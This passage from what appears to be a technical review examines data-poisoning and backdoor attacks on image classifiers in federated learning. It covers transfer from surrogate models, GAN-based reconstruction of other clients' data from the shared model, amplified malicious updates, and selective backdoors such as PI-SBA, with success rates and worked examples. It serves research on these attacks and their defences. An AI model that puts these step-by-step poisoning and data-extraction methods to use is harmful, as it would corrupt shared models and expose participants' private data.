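ShortcutGen also assumes that the attacker can alter the whole training set, which is realistic for someone protecting their own photographs but not for most outsiders. Clean data weakens this kind of poison. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* (2025) reports a test of a different perturbation method with half the training data left clean. The model reached 69.7% accuracy, well above guessing, but training on the clean half alone gave 91.2%, so the poisoned half still did harm.

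### Why poison might transfer

The argument for using a surrogate has three premises:

1. Different networks that train on the same data learn similar features.
2. The poison works through those shared features, and not through peculiarities of the surrogate.
3. The victim trains in much the same way as the surrogate did, from a similar starting point.

If all three hold, poison that harms the surrogate should also harm the victim.

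The first premise is only partly true. *DiffUE* (2026), which uses a diffusion-based model to make unlearnable examples, reports that poison made with ResNet-18 loses some of its effect on other architectures because their feature representations differ. The paper also maps the image regions that each network relied on. DiffUE's poison shifted these regions consistently across architectures. With an older method, the regions varied between networks, and many networks still recognised a dog by its face.

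Some poison may transfer because its signal is simple enough for almost any model to learn. Hapuarachchi and Xiong trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict the labels of CIFAR-10 training images. It fitted 48% of the clean images but 99% of those perturbed by DeepConfuse. Any neural network should be able to learn a signal that a linear model can, whether or not the networks learn similar features from ordinary images. This can't be the whole explanation, because autoregressive perturbations, another kind of unlearnable example, also lower accuracy, yet the linear model fitted only 49% of the images perturbed that way.

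The newest generators depend less on the particular surrogate they were trained against. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) describes FUSE, a generator trained against ResNet-18. Seven other architectures trained on CIFAR-10 images poisoned by FUSE reached accuracies between 10% and 16%. They included two transformers and an MLP-Mixer, which process images very differently from ResNet-18. With GUE, an older generator, accuracies were between 13% and 25%. With TUE (Transferable Unlearnable Examples), one of the transformers reached 50%.

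Small differences between such figures may not mean much. For GUE on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18 victim, *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* reports 8.4% accuracy, while *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) reports 22.8%. The accuracies of the two papers' clean models were within half a point of each other, so the gap probably comes from how each team ran the attack.

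### Victims that train differently

The third premise fails most often. Victims commonly start from a network pretrained on a large set of other images instead of from random weights. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested existing poisons on victims pretrained on ImageNet. They made each poison with the same architecture as its victim, so a mismatch in architecture cannot explain the results. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10. BAIT is the generator they designed in response.

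| Victim | GUE, trained from scratch | GUE, pretrained | BAIT, pretrained | No poison, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 13.3% | 23.2% | 14.4% | 84.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 13.0% | 71.4% | 14.8% | 86.5% |
| VGG-11 | 23.9% | 45.8% | 22.1% | 88.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 13.7% | 72.3% | 20.3% | 87.2% |

A pretrained network can already recognise real features, so it relies less on the shortcut. When Li, Xu and colleagues replaced the pretrained layers of a ResNet-18 with randomly initialised ones, a few at a time, the poison steadily regained its effect.

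Three older methods still left accuracies of 56% to 83% on CIFAR-10 when Li, Xu and colleagues gave them a pretrained surrogate, so the surrogate alone is not enough. BAIT also changes the objective, training its generator to make perturbations that push images towards wrong classes. Its poison still worked when the victim's pretraining data differed from the surrogate's. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 21% for victims pretrained on CIFAR-100 and 10% for those pretrained on photographs of house numbers.

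The poison's effectiveness also depends on how the victim trains. Hapuarachchi and Xiong tested adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs deliberately perturbed to mislead it. A VGG19 victim trained this way on DeepConfuse's poison reached 84.9%, about the same as with clean data. Removing fine detail from the images also helps the victim, and raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on TUE's poison from 10% to 52%. FUSE was trained to withstand such filtering, and *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* reports victim accuracies of about 10% with the filter and 11% with adversarial training. A generator can therefore be made to overcome these defences, but the attacker has to anticipate how the victim will train.

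### A few precise samples

Unlearnable examples can repeat a simple signal across a whole dataset. An outsider who can poison only a few dozen images needs each one to have a precise effect, and such poison transfers less well to other models.

*Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion* (Souri, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) makes poison of this kind with a diffusion model instead of a GAN. A poisoning objective gently steers the model as it generates images of a chosen class. An existing attack then adds small perturbations, and the attacker keeps the most promising results. The images' labels remain believable, as human annotators classified 96.8% of the generated images correctly before the perturbations, compared with 93% of natural ones.

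The poisoning objective approximates the two-level problem by matching gradients on a surrogate. For $N$ poisoned images $x_i + \delta_i$ with labels $y_i$, the original form of the objective minimises

$$1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\Big(\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(x_i + \delta_i,\, y_i),\; \nabla_\theta \mathcal{A}\Big)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is low when the model makes the mistake that the attacker wants. If the two gradients point the same way, a training step on the poison also moves the surrogate towards that mistake.

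In the main experiments the attacker knew the victim's architecture, a ResNet-18, but not its parameters. Souri and colleagues then tried the poison on other architectures. These are the success rates of their backdoor attack on CIFAR-10, where 50 images are 0.1% of the training set:

| Victim | ASR, 25 poisoned images | ASR, 50 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (same as surrogate) | 35.3% | 47.7% |
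| ResNet-34 | 26.2% | 39.6% |
| VGG11 | 9.8% | 12.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 10.7% | 13.2% |

The attack kept most of its effect on ResNet-34, a deeper version of the surrogate. On the two less similar networks, the ASR with 50 images fell by almost three-quarters. Attacks on single chosen images also succeeded less often on networks less similar to the surrogate. With 50 poisoned images, they succeeded 70% of the time on ResNet-18 and 37.5% on ResNet-34. On MobileNet-V2, the rate was 13.75% even with 100 images. These single-image rates are imprecise because they come from only ten pairs of target image and poison class.

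An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture can use several surrogates at once. Souri and colleagues tried six, two each of ResNet-18, MobileNet-V2 and VGG11. With 50 poisoned images, the attack success rate rose from 12.6% to 19.3% on VGG11 but fell from 47.7% to 24.2% on ResNet-18. All three victim architectures were among the surrogates, so this doesn't show how well the poison would work on an architecture the attacker left out.

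The surrogate seems to matter less in some backdoor attacks. *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping* (2025) tests a backdoor that makes the model assign images with the trigger to several target classes. Changing the surrogate's architecture and optimiser altered the attack success rate (ASR) by at most 3.28 percentage points, probably because the attack depends mainly on the trigger and the surrogate only helps to choose the target classes. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) also reports an attack that works whichever model trains on the data, though it does not use a GAN.

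### One pooled dataset

In nearly all of these experiments, the surrogate and the victim learned from the same dataset. Souri and colleagues list as a limitation that they need all or most of the training set to train the diffusion model. None of the experiments divided the data among clients, so their success rates are not evidence about attacks on non-IID clients.

Client C would have to train a surrogate on the digits 7 to 9 alone. That surrogate could not recognise a 2, so a generator trained against it would learn nothing about where the victim separates 2s from 7s. ShortcutGen's weak results on unfamiliar datasets suggest that this would be a serious handicap, but they are not a direct test, because those images came from a different source, while the digits C lacks come from the same source as the ones it has.

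## Recovering other participants' data from the shared model

Client C has no 2s, but the global model it receives can recognise them. Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz (2017), in *Deep Models Under the GAN*, showed that a participant in C's position can use the shared model as a GAN's discriminator to train a generator that makes images of a class missing from the participant's own data. They wanted to show that collaborative training leaks private data, and did not try to damage the model. Poisoning researchers adopted the method two years later.

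### A classifier in place of a discriminator

Because C has no real 2s with which to train an ordinary discriminator, it copies the global model each time it arrives, feeds generated images into the copy, and adjusts the generator to raise the probability that the copy assigns to the class it wants. If $f_a(x; w_t)$ is the probability that the global model with parameters $w_t$ gives to class $a$ for an image $x$, the simplest version of the generator's task in round $t$ is

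$$\min_{G}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[-\log f_a(G(z);\, w_t)\big]$$

Only the generator changes in this step. Its gradients pass through the copy, so C needs the model's parameters, not just its outputs. As the honest clients improve the global model, C's copy gets better at recognising 2s, which gives the generator better feedback. Hitaj and colleagues compare the process to police sketching, in which an artist who has never seen the suspect works from a witness's description.

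In this simple version, the global model was trained to separate 2s from other digits, but not real 2s from fake ones. Mei and colleagues found that a generator trained against the unmodified global model produced poor images for this reason. Classifiers can also be confidently wrong about images that look nothing like the class, so a generator could meet its objective with such images. Hitaj and colleagues cite an experiment in which slight changes to pictures of a school bus, a temple and a mantis made a network classify all three as an ostrich.

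Hitaj and colleagues dealt with this by mislabelling the fakes. The victim has classes $a$ and $b$, and the attacker has class $b$ and an invented class $c$. The attacker labels its generated images of $a$ as $c$, trains on them and uploads the result. Suppose one of C's early fakes scores 0.8 as a 2. After C has trained on it under the invented label, the next global model might score it 0.3 as a 2 and 0.6 as the invented class, while client A's training keeps the scores of real 2s high. To raise its score again, the generator has to produce the features that real 2s have and the fake lacked, so client A's training makes up for C's lack of real samples.

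When Hitaj and colleagues recovered images of 0s and 3s from a victim, the images were much clearer with the invented class than without it, even after only 50 passes through each participant's data. Mei and colleagues later used a similar tactic, which they call pre-poisoning. In each round, they labeled a small number of generated images as the backdoor's target class, and this also improved the images.

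### What the generator recovered

Hitaj and colleagues used an older form of collaborative training, in which participants take turns training and may share only some of their parameters. They argued that federated learning should be equally vulnerable, since every device also downloads the model.

In the MNIST test, the victim had the digits 0 to 4 and the attacker had 5 to 9. The generator produced recognisable digits from the victim's half, even when the participants exchanged only 10% of the parameters at a time. A second test used the AT&T faces, a set of 400 greyscale photographs of 40 people. The victim and the attacker each had the photographs of 20 people. The reconstructed faces were recognisable but sometimes noisy. The largest test had 41 participants. Forty each held photographs of one person, while the attacker had no data and trained only on its generator's output, yet still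 reconstructed a victim's face.

The evidence for these results is a set of generated images, some printed beside the closest real training image. Hitaj and colleagues did not report how often the generator succeeded or how varied its images were.

Hitaj and colleagues found that the generator began to give good results once the shared model was about 80% accurate, so an attacker has to wait for the honest participants to train a reasonable model. The attacker also has to know which labels the others use, but participants normally agree on these in advance. Adding noise to the shared parameters stopped the attack only when it also stopped the model from learning. That noise was meant to hide individual training examples. Hitaj and colleagues expected that noise designed to hide a participant's whole dataset would protect it, but they did not know how to build a practical system that way.

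An attacker who labels fake 2s as an invented class is already adding mislabelled training data, but this did little damage. In the test that compared images with and without the invented class, the shared model still exceeded 97% accuracy on MNIST. No real test image belongs to the invented class, so the model could learn it without confusing the real digits. To cause harm, the attacker has to mislabel the fakes as another real class.

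### From inference to poisoning

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attack in Federated Learning using Generative Adversarial Nets*, did this. Three of the same researchers then worked on *PoisonGAN* (2021), which calls the generation step Data_Gen and uses it for both label flipping and backdoors. For client C, the attack would go as follows:

1. C joins as an ordinary client and behaves honestly while the global model becomes accurate.
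2. Each time C receives a new global model, it uses the model as the discriminator and trains its generator a little further towards 2s.
3. Once the generated 2s are good enough, C labels them as 7s. For a backdoor, it would add a trigger to them and give them the target label.
4. C trains its copy of the global model on these samples.
5. C multiplies the resulting update by an amplification factor and sends it to the server.

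The generator can keep improving during the attack because Data_Gen uses each new version of the global model instead of a single copy. Only steps 2 and 3 depend on the GAN, and the multiplication in step 5 would work equally well with real images.

A backdoor's trigger can be a feature already present in the images, such as a striped wall behind a car, rather than a patch. According to Mei and colleagues, PoisonGAN reproduces an earlier federated backdoor of this kind. They regard such triggers as less flexible than patches because the attacker cannot choose where to put them.

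The best-known result for these attacks is from Zhang and colleagues, whose abstract reports more than 80% accuracy on both the poisoning task and the main task. Accuracy on the poisoning task is presumably the ASR. The figure is hard to interpret because the abstract doesn't give the dataset, data split, share of malicious participants or amplification factor. On MNIST, 80% main task accuracy would mean serious damage, since McMahan and colleagues reached 99% even with two digits per client. It could be close to normal on a harder dataset. *PoisonGAN*'s abstract says only that both of its attacks were effective.

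Surveys have sometimes confused the two papers. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) credits the 80% figure to PoisonGAN, although it appears in the 2019 paper's abstract. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) still describes GAN-based poisoning mainly through these two attacks.

### How a scaled update survives averaging

Suppose a single number $w$ measures how far the global model has moved towards reading 2s as 7s. At 0 it reads them correctly, and above 0.5 it calls them 7s. Ten clients with equal amounts of data take part in every round, and one of them is malicious. Training on the poison takes the attacker's copy all the way to 1. Each honest client's training removes 30% of whatever poison the model contains when it arrives. With an amplification factor $\lambda$, one round of averaging gives

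$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{10}\Big[\lambda\,(1 - w_t) \;-\; 9 \times 0.3\, w_t\Big]$$

The attacker's update is the first term in the brackets, and the nine honest updates are the second. Starting from a clean model, the value of $w$ develops like this:

| Amplification factor | After one round | After four rounds | Long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no amplification) | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
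| 10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| 40 | 4.00 | −106 | None, swings ever more widely |

Without amplification, the attacker never succeeds, even if it takes part in every round, because once $w$ reaches 0.27 the honest clients remove as much poison each round as the attacker adds. Amplification by a factor of three crosses the threshold in the fourth round, and a factor of ten lets the attacker take over the model in one round. If the attacker then leaves, ten honest clients bring $w$ down to 0.70 in the next round and 0.49 the round after, and the model classifies 2s correctly again.

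In the last row, the factor is far too large for the number of clients. The update overshoots, the attacker's next update overshoots in the other direction, and the model becomes useless for everyone. Mei and colleagues report that PoisonGAN used factors of up to 40. A factor of 40 would behave as in the table in a round of ten equal clients, but would replace the model exactly in a round of 40. The effect of a factor therefore depends on the number of clients in the round. Several attackers can also split the factor, as Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues point out, so two attackers in a round of ten would need a factor of only five each.

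Real networks have millions of parameters and respond less regularly, but experiments show a similar pattern. Mei and colleagues varied the amplification factor in PI-SBA, their GAN-assisted backdoor, with label skew and 100 clients, 10% of them malicious. The server chose ten clients per round, at least one of them malicious. Tripling the updates raised the ASR on MNIST by as much as 50% compared with no amplification. A factor of ten lowered the ASR on MNIST and on a collection of faces from YouTube videos. They suggest that this factor also amplified a part of their training objective that restrains the backdoor, so overshooting may not fully explain the drop.

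The 50% gain came from multiplication alone, as the method of generating data was the same, which suggests that much of the success reported for attacks of this type comes from amplification. Later attacks also use amplification. For example, PoiCGAN, by Liu and colleagues, scales the malicious model's parameters, although it does not need to recover anyone else's images.

### Private data or a typical example

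Whether the generated images reveal private data depends on what each class contains. In the test with 41 participants, each class contained images of one person, so a typical image of the class looked like that person. An MNIST class contains digits by many writers, so a typical 3 reveals little about any of them. The generator does not literally average the images in a class, nor does it copy them. Hitaj and colleagues stress that their reconstructed face was not in the training set, even though it looked almost the same as a photograph that was.

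Hitaj and colleagues accept that their results "may or may not be regarded as privacy violations". If a victim's device holds ordinary medical records, the attacker gets invented records that look ordinary and learns nothing of interest. If all the records are from cancer patients, the invented ones will look like cancer records, and the attacker learns something about the victim's patients. Generated images can also reveal what an unexplained label stands for. When they ran a GAN on the horse class of CIFAR-10, the images were clear enough to show that the class contained animals, probably horses.

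The attack cannot tell clients apart. *Beyond Inferring Class Representatives* describes GAN attacks of this kind as recovering representatives of a class from the data of all clients together. If clients A and B both held 2s, C's generator would learn what 2s look like in general, and C could not tell whose they were. *What Are Machine Learning Models Hiding?* treats this kind of leakage as normal, since any useful classifier may reveal what members of a class look like. It focuses on models that also memorise facts about their training data that the task does not require.

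Later work has applied the recovery step to other data. *Information Stealing in Federated Learning Systems Based on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) describes attacks on three datasets. In *Exposing Privacy Vulnerabilities in Federated Learning* (2025), Islam, Neupane and colleagues reconstructed brain scans of chosen classes but did not poison the model. If a class covers many patients, a reconstructed scan could show what the condition looks like without exposing any one patient.

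A poisoner needs private data less than an attacker who is trying to learn what the data contains. C wants images that the global model classifies as 2s, whether or not anyone actually wrote them. A typical 2 is therefore a reasonable start, provided that C can make enough different ones.

### One class and little variety

Mei and colleagues compared their own generator with PoisonGAN and the method of Hitaj and colleagues on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the YouTube faces. The older methods recovered one class at a time and produced nearly identical images. According to Mei and colleagues, these methods work only when the members of a class look alike. They judged the images by eye and had a rival method, but their claim fits the choice of data in the 2017 experiments. Each AT&T class is ten photographs of the same face, and handwritten 3s have much the same shape. The trucks in CIFAR-10 differ in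 colour, angle and background, so no single image is typical of them.

Mei and colleagues attribute the repetition to mode collapse. The generator's objective encourages mode collapse because no term in it rewards variety. If the global model assigns one image a probability of 0.99, the generator can produce that image for every noise input and still score very well.

For C, this means the poison could make the model misclassify one style of 2 and leave the others unaffected. Amplification does not solve this, since it strengthens the same narrow effect. Recovering a second class would require running the generator again with a different target. PI-SBA addresses both problems by rewarding the generator for covering many classes and varying its images.

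### Attacks on unfamiliar data

All of these attackers know something about the other participants' data, if only which classes exist. In *GAN-Based Privacy Abuse Attack on Federated Learning in IoT Networks*, Hao, Hussain and colleagues (2024) criticise security tests of federated learning for assuming that attackers know how the data is distributed. In their attack, a malicious participant without this knowledge poses as an honest client, uses a GAN to generate a dataset similar to those of other participants, and then covertly poisons it.

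Hao and colleagues tested the attack on MNIST and on network traffic from Internet of Things devices such as cameras and sensors. The traffic data is an important addition because the other experiments use images, which a person can check by eye. An attacker cannot easily tell by looking whether a generated traffic record is realistic. The abstract describes the attack as successful on both datasets but gives no success rate or malicious share, so it shows that the idea can extend beyond images but not how well.

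The criticism applies only partly to the earlier work. In the test with 41 participants, the attacker had no data from which to estimate a distribution. But it knew the number of classes and which one it wanted to recover, and an attacker on a network of unfamiliar devices may not know even that.

### A weak result in 2025

*Temporal Analysis of Adversarial Attacks in Federated Learning* (Mapakshi, Akther and Stamp, 2025) comes closest to a recent retest. Each client had seven of the ten MNIST digits, and a quarter of the clients were malicious. To lower overall accuracy, each malicious client used a conditional GAN to generate images of the three digits it lacked, labelled them as digits it did have, and trained on them. Mapakshi and colleagues describe no amplification for this attack.

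They compared it with two other attacks, label flipping on real images and a form of model poisoning in which clients magnify their updates to drag the global model towards a random one. The table gives the accuracy of four kinds of model when the attackers were active in all ten rounds.

| Attack | Convolutional network | Logistic regression | LSTM (a recurrent network) | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
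| None | 94.5% | 86.8% | 97.2% | 77.7% |
| Mislabelled GAN images | 91.7% | 86.6% | 96.0% | 55.1% |
| Label flipping on real images | 88.1% | 61.9% | 96.6% | 72.4% |
| Model poisoning | 9.8% | 65.0% | 14.3% | Not tested |

Mapakshi and colleagues call the GAN attack "surprisingly weak". It lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 2.8 percentage points, even with 25 malicious clients out of 100. Model poisoning by the same number of clients reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing.

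Even the 2.8 points may overstate the effect. The accuracies without an attack are identical in all three sets of results, but the paper describes the seven-digit split only for the GAN attack. If the clean models trained on a more even split, label skew caused some of the fall.

The same problem could explain the large fall in accuracy for the random forest, which combines many decision trees. A tree trained by an honest client whose data contains no 2s cannot predict a 2, whether or not there is an attack. Accuracy fell to 58.3% when the attackers were active in only three of the ten rounds, nearly as far as when they were active in all ten. If the poison were the main cause, the shorter attack should have done much less harm.

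This attack differed from the one Zhang and colleagues designed. It had no single target, and clients lacking different digits would have taught the model different mistakes, which partly cancel when updates are averaged. Overall accuracy also would not show whether the model had become much worse at recognizing one digit. With only ten rounds, a generator that learned from the global model would have had very few versions of it to learn from, and the paper explains only briefly how the generator learned the missing digits. Still, the result is evidence that a client relying on generated samples alone, which recovers a missing class, mislabels it and sends an ordinary update, may do little harm even when a quarter of the other clients do the same.

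## Label skew and generated samples of missing classes

Client C can attempt a backdoor by adding a small patch to its own 7s, 8s and 9s and labelling them as 0s, but label skew makes this less likely to work. Mei and colleagues designed PI-SBA to make the attack more effective by generating samples of the classes a client lacks.

### The heterogeneity index

Zawad, Ali and colleagues (2021), in *Curse or Redemption?*, measured label skew with a heterogeneity index, which PI-SBA's experiments also use. If each client holds $n_c$ of the $N$ classes, the index is

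$$HI = 1 - \frac{n_c - 1}{N - 1}$$

With ten classes, this gives 1 − 4/9 = 0.56 when each client holds five classes and 1 − 3/9 = 0.67 when each holds four.

| Digits per client | Index | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | Even split |
| 7 | 0.33 | Mislabelled GAN images, Mapakshi and colleagues |
| 5 | 0.56 | MNIST test by Hitaj and colleagues |
| 4 | 0.67 | Client A |
| 3 | 0.78 | Clients B and C |
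| 2 | 0.89 | Skewed MNIST split by McMahan and colleagues |
| 1 | 1 | One digit per client |

The second row may help explain why the GAN attack Mapakshi and colleagues tested was so weak. With seven digits per client, about seven in ten honest clients had correctly labelled examples of any digit the attackers mislabelled.

The index ignores proportions. A client with 990 samples of the digit 7, five of 8 and five of 9 gets the same score as one with equal numbers of all three. Many recent papers instead divide each class among the clients at random, using a Dirichlet distribution with parameter α. When α is small, a few clients get most of each class. There is no exact conversion between α and the index.

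### Why skew weakens a backdoor

C trains the model to respond to the patch on 7s, 8s and 9s, but the model may not respond to it on a 2. Suppose the patch works on 95% of 7s, 8s and 9s and on 30% of the digits 1 to 6. The ASR over the digits 1 to 9 would be about 52% (0s don't count, because they are already 0s). If C could also train on patched examples of the digits 1 to 6, and this raised their rate to 80%, the ASR would be 85%.

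The honest clients' updates also weaken the patch's effect. Client A trains only on 0s to 3s, so its model overfits and relies too heavily on the features that distinguish those four digits. Zawad and colleagues suggest that these exaggerated features suppress the trigger, which in an extreme case becomes little more than noise to the model.

They tested backdoors on CIFAR-10, FEMNIST (handwritten characters grouped by writer) and tweets labelled as positive or negative. Half of the clients in each round were malicious and added the trigger to half of their data. As the index rose, the median ASR fell and results varied more between repeated runs. The same happened when they created the skew with a different sampling method. Mei and colleagues later found the same decline with two other backdoor attacks.

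The repeated runs differed in which classes the malicious clients held. To study this, Zawad and colleagues kept the skew fixed and tried 25 different mixes of classes, and the ASR changed a great deal from one mix to another. Adding more attackers or more poisoned samples did not reliably raise it. What did predict it was how closely the attackers' mix matched that of the whole training set, which they measured with the chi-squared distance:

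$$\chi^2 = \sum_{i} \frac{(O_i - E_i)^2}{E_i}$$

Here $O_i$ is the share of class $i$ in the attackers' data and $E_i$ is its share in all the training data. If C has equal numbers of three digits out of ten, the distance is 2.33. Adding as many 2s as it has of each of those digits would reduce the distance to 1.5, and equal numbers of all ten digits would reduce it to 0.

In another test, the attackers built their datasets to match what they believed was the overall mix. When they knew the true mix, the ASR was 84% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on FEMNIST. When Zawad and colleagues gave them a false mix, the ASR fell to 33% and 45% at a distance of 0.5 from the true mix, and to 18% and 24% at a distance of 0.9.

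This is the best argument for generating missing classes, but these attackers had real images to choose from. An attacker with a generator can match the proportions exactly but still have poor images.

An attacker who controls the order of training can also recover some of the lost effect without a generator. A client trains on its data in small batches, and most attackers spread their poison evenly across them. Zawad and colleagues put all of it in the last batch, so that training on clean batches would not weaken the backdoor before the client sent its update. This attack was less sensitive to skew, and its advantage over evenly spread poison grew as the skew increased. In one test the poison made up only 0.2% of all the training data.

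### PI-SBA's generator

PI-SBA's generator also uses the global model as its discriminator, but it has a new objective. It minimises

$$L_G = L_{oh} + L_{fs} + \gamma\,(L_{ie} + L_{ms})$$

where $\gamma$ balances the first two terms, which concern realism, against the last two, which concern variety.

- $L_{oh}$ is low when the global model classifies an image confidently, whatever the class. It equals $-\log$ of the highest class probability, so an image whose best score is 0.4 has a loss of 0.92, and one whose best score is 0.95 has a loss of 0.05.
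- $L_{fs}$ is low when an image produces strong features in an intermediate layer of the model. Mei and colleagues reason that such an image is more likely to resemble the original training data.
- $L_{ie}$ is low when a batch of images is balanced across the classes. It is the negative entropy of the model's average output over the batch. For ten classes, it is 0 if the model is certain that every image is a 2, and −2.30 if the images are spread evenly.
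- $L_{ms}$ is meant to prevent mode collapse within a class. It compares how much the model's outputs differ for two images with how much the noise inputs behind them differ, and the generator tries to make this ratio large.

The last term may not work as intended, because Mei and colleagues measure the difference between two images by the class probabilities the global model gives them. If the model gives two images a probability near 1 of being a 2, its outputs for them are nearly identical, however different the handwriting. The term therefore seems to encourage variety between classes more than variety within a class. Even so, the generated images looked more varied within each class than those from the older methods.

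In each round of this first stage, C would receive the global model and train its generator against it for 1,000 iterations, saving the images whose loss falls below a threshold. It would then pre-poison the model by mixing a few generated images, labelled as the backdoor's target class, into each batch of its own training data and sending the server the resulting update. Unlike the invented label that Hitaj and colleagues used, the target class is real, so PI-SBA starts poisoning the model while it is still collecting data.

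After enough rounds, C has a supplementary dataset that covers the digits it lacked, and it can use this in any backdoor attack.

### The gain for ordinary backdoors

Mei and colleagues tested PI-SBA on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the YouTube faces for 500 rounds. Ten of the 100 clients were malicious, and each round included ten clients, at least one of them malicious. Every client had at least 1,000 images, some of them rotated, cropped or flipped copies. This setup is more like a group of organisations, such as hospitals or banks, than like millions of phones with little data each. Mei and colleagues leave the phone setting to future work.

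They measured the effect of the generated data by running one existing backdoor attack on CIFAR-10 and another on MNIST, each with and without it. They repeated every test ten times with different target classes. The ASR fell as the index rose when the attacks ran without generated data, but stayed stable with it. Under extreme skew, the ASR was 20 to 60 percentage points higher with generated data.

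The generator needs the global model's parameters, so these results are evidence about non-IID data but not about black-box attacks. Mei and colleagues suggest restricting clients' access to the global model as a defence.

The test also does not show that the images have to belong to the missing classes. In *DarkFed*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors with images unrelated to the task. They fine-tuned a model trained on CIFAR-10 on photographs of road signs, some of which carried a trigger. They preserved the model's accuracy by training it to give the same outputs as before on the road signs without a trigger. The ASR on CIFAR-10 images was 99.8%. With random noise in place of the road signs, it was between 80% and 98%, depending on how they generated the noise.

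DarkFed also worked in federated learning. With 100 clients, 20 of them fake and holding no relevant data, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 approached 100% within about 20 rounds. Li and colleagues argue that a backdoor depends on the link between the trigger and the target class, and much less on the images that carry the trigger. This conflicts with Mei and colleagues' view that a trigger does not generalise to classes missing from the attacker's data.

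The two views may be compatible. The least varied noise gave the lowest ASR, which suggests that the trigger has to appear on varied images, but not necessarily on images of the right classes. If so, variety alone could explain some of PI-SBA's gain, and C might do as well with pictures of road signs. Li and colleagues did not report a test with label skew, so nobody has compared the two approaches in the setting where PI-SBA is claimed to have an advantage.

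### A backdoor for chosen classes

Road signs would be less useful for PI-SBA's second stage, where the trigger affects only classes the attacker chooses. Mei and colleagues imagine several companies, each with different kinds of customers, training a model together. One company wants the model to fail on its rivals' customers but work normally on its own customers. It needs samples of the chosen classes to teach the model to respond to the trigger, and samples of the other classes to teach it to ignore the trigger.

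The attacker trains its copy of the global model on

$$L = L(f(x_s^*),\, y_t) + 0.1\, L(f(x_{ns}^*),\, y_{ns}) + 0.1\, L(f(x),\, y)$$

In the first term, $x_s^*$ is a sample of a chosen class with the trigger added, and $y_t$ is the target label. In the second, $x_{ns}^*$ is a sample of another class with the trigger added, and $y_{ns}$ is its correct label, which is kept. The third term is ordinary training on clean data. The second and third terms each have a weight of 0.1, so the misclassification has ten times the weight of either.

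ASR here covers only the chosen classes. To measure whether the attack leaves the others alone, Mei and colleagues use a backdoor score:

$$BS = \frac{2 S_1 S_2}{S_1 + S_2}$$

$S_1$ is the share of triggered images from the chosen classes that the model gets wrong, and $S_2$ is the share of triggered images from the other classes that it gets right. Both equal 1 for a perfect attack.

| Dataset | Chosen classes | ASR | Drop in main task accuracy | Backdoor score |
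|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 81% | 1 point | 0.86 |
| MNIST | 3 | 76% | 3 points | 0.79 |
| MNIST | 5 | 74% | 3 points | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 78% | 3 points | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 75% | 4 points | 0.82 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 65% | 4 points | 0.69 |
| YouTube faces | 1 | 71% | 5 points | 0.81 |
| YouTube faces | 3 | 68% | 5 points | 0.78 |
| YouTube faces | 5 | 59% | 5 points | 0.74 |

These results use the default index of 0.6, which corresponds to between four and five classes per client on the ten-class datasets. The ASR falls as the attacker chooses more classes, although this makes the attack more like an ordinary backdoor, which affects every class and might be expected to be easier. Mei and colleagues suggest that the task is hardest when about half of the classes are chosen, because the chosen and unchosen classes then pull the model in opposite directions with similar strength.

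The attackers also tripled their updates before sending them, which Mei and colleagues report raised the ASR on MNIST by up to 50%. If the 76% in the table includes that full gain, the ASR without tripling would have been about 51% for a relative increase, or 26% for an increase in percentage points.

Zawad and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from amplification. A factor of 5 or 10 raised their ASR only slightly and lowered main task accuracy. The benefit was probably small because half of the clients in each round were malicious, so the attackers already had as much weight as the honest clients. A single PI-SBA attacker in a round of ten has a tenth of the weight.

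### The cost to the other classes

Mei and colleagues found that this attack's success rate rose with the heterogeneity index on all three datasets, whereas ordinary backdoors get weaker as skew increases. They conclude that the attack can take advantage of skew.

On CIFAR-10, however, the backdoor score barely changed while the ASR rose. Mei and colleagues infer that the model was getting worse on the classes the attack was supposed to leave alone. Suppose the model misclassifies 80% of the triggered images from the chosen classes and correctly classifies 84% of the others, for a backdoor score of 0.82. If the first figure rises to 90% and the score stays the same, the second must have fallen to about 75%.

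The table shows that the attack also affects the other classes, even at the default level of skew. Every successful attack is also a misclassification, so $S_1$ must be at least as high as the ASR. For MNIST with three chosen classes, $S_1$ is therefore between 0.76 and 1, and the backdoor score of 0.79 implies that $S_2$ is between about 0.65 and 0.82. The model therefore misclassified at least about 18% of triggered digits from classes that were supposed to be immune. A clean model should make far fewer mistakes on MNIST, even under strong skew. Main task accuracy fell by only three points because it is measured only on images without the trigger.

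The attack is selective, but not very precise. The rise in ASR under greater skew probably comes partly from a loss of precision. An attacker with fewer real classes has fewer real examples for training the model to ignore the trigger, and has to rely on generated ones. If the generated examples are poor, the trigger will start to affect every class, as in an ordinary backdoor. This explanation is untested, and skew itself could account for part of the pattern on CIFAR-10, because a model trained on more skewed data makes more mistakes on every class.

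This matters a great deal to a company that wants to protect its own customers. An attacker who only wants the chosen classes to fail cares mainly because unexpected errors could reveal the attack.

### Gradient matching instead of a GAN

*Sybil-based Virtual Data Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) deals with missing classes without generating samples of them. The attacker controls several genuine clients and pools their information. It also creates sybils, fake clients with no data of their own, and gives them poisoned images that the paper calls virtual data.

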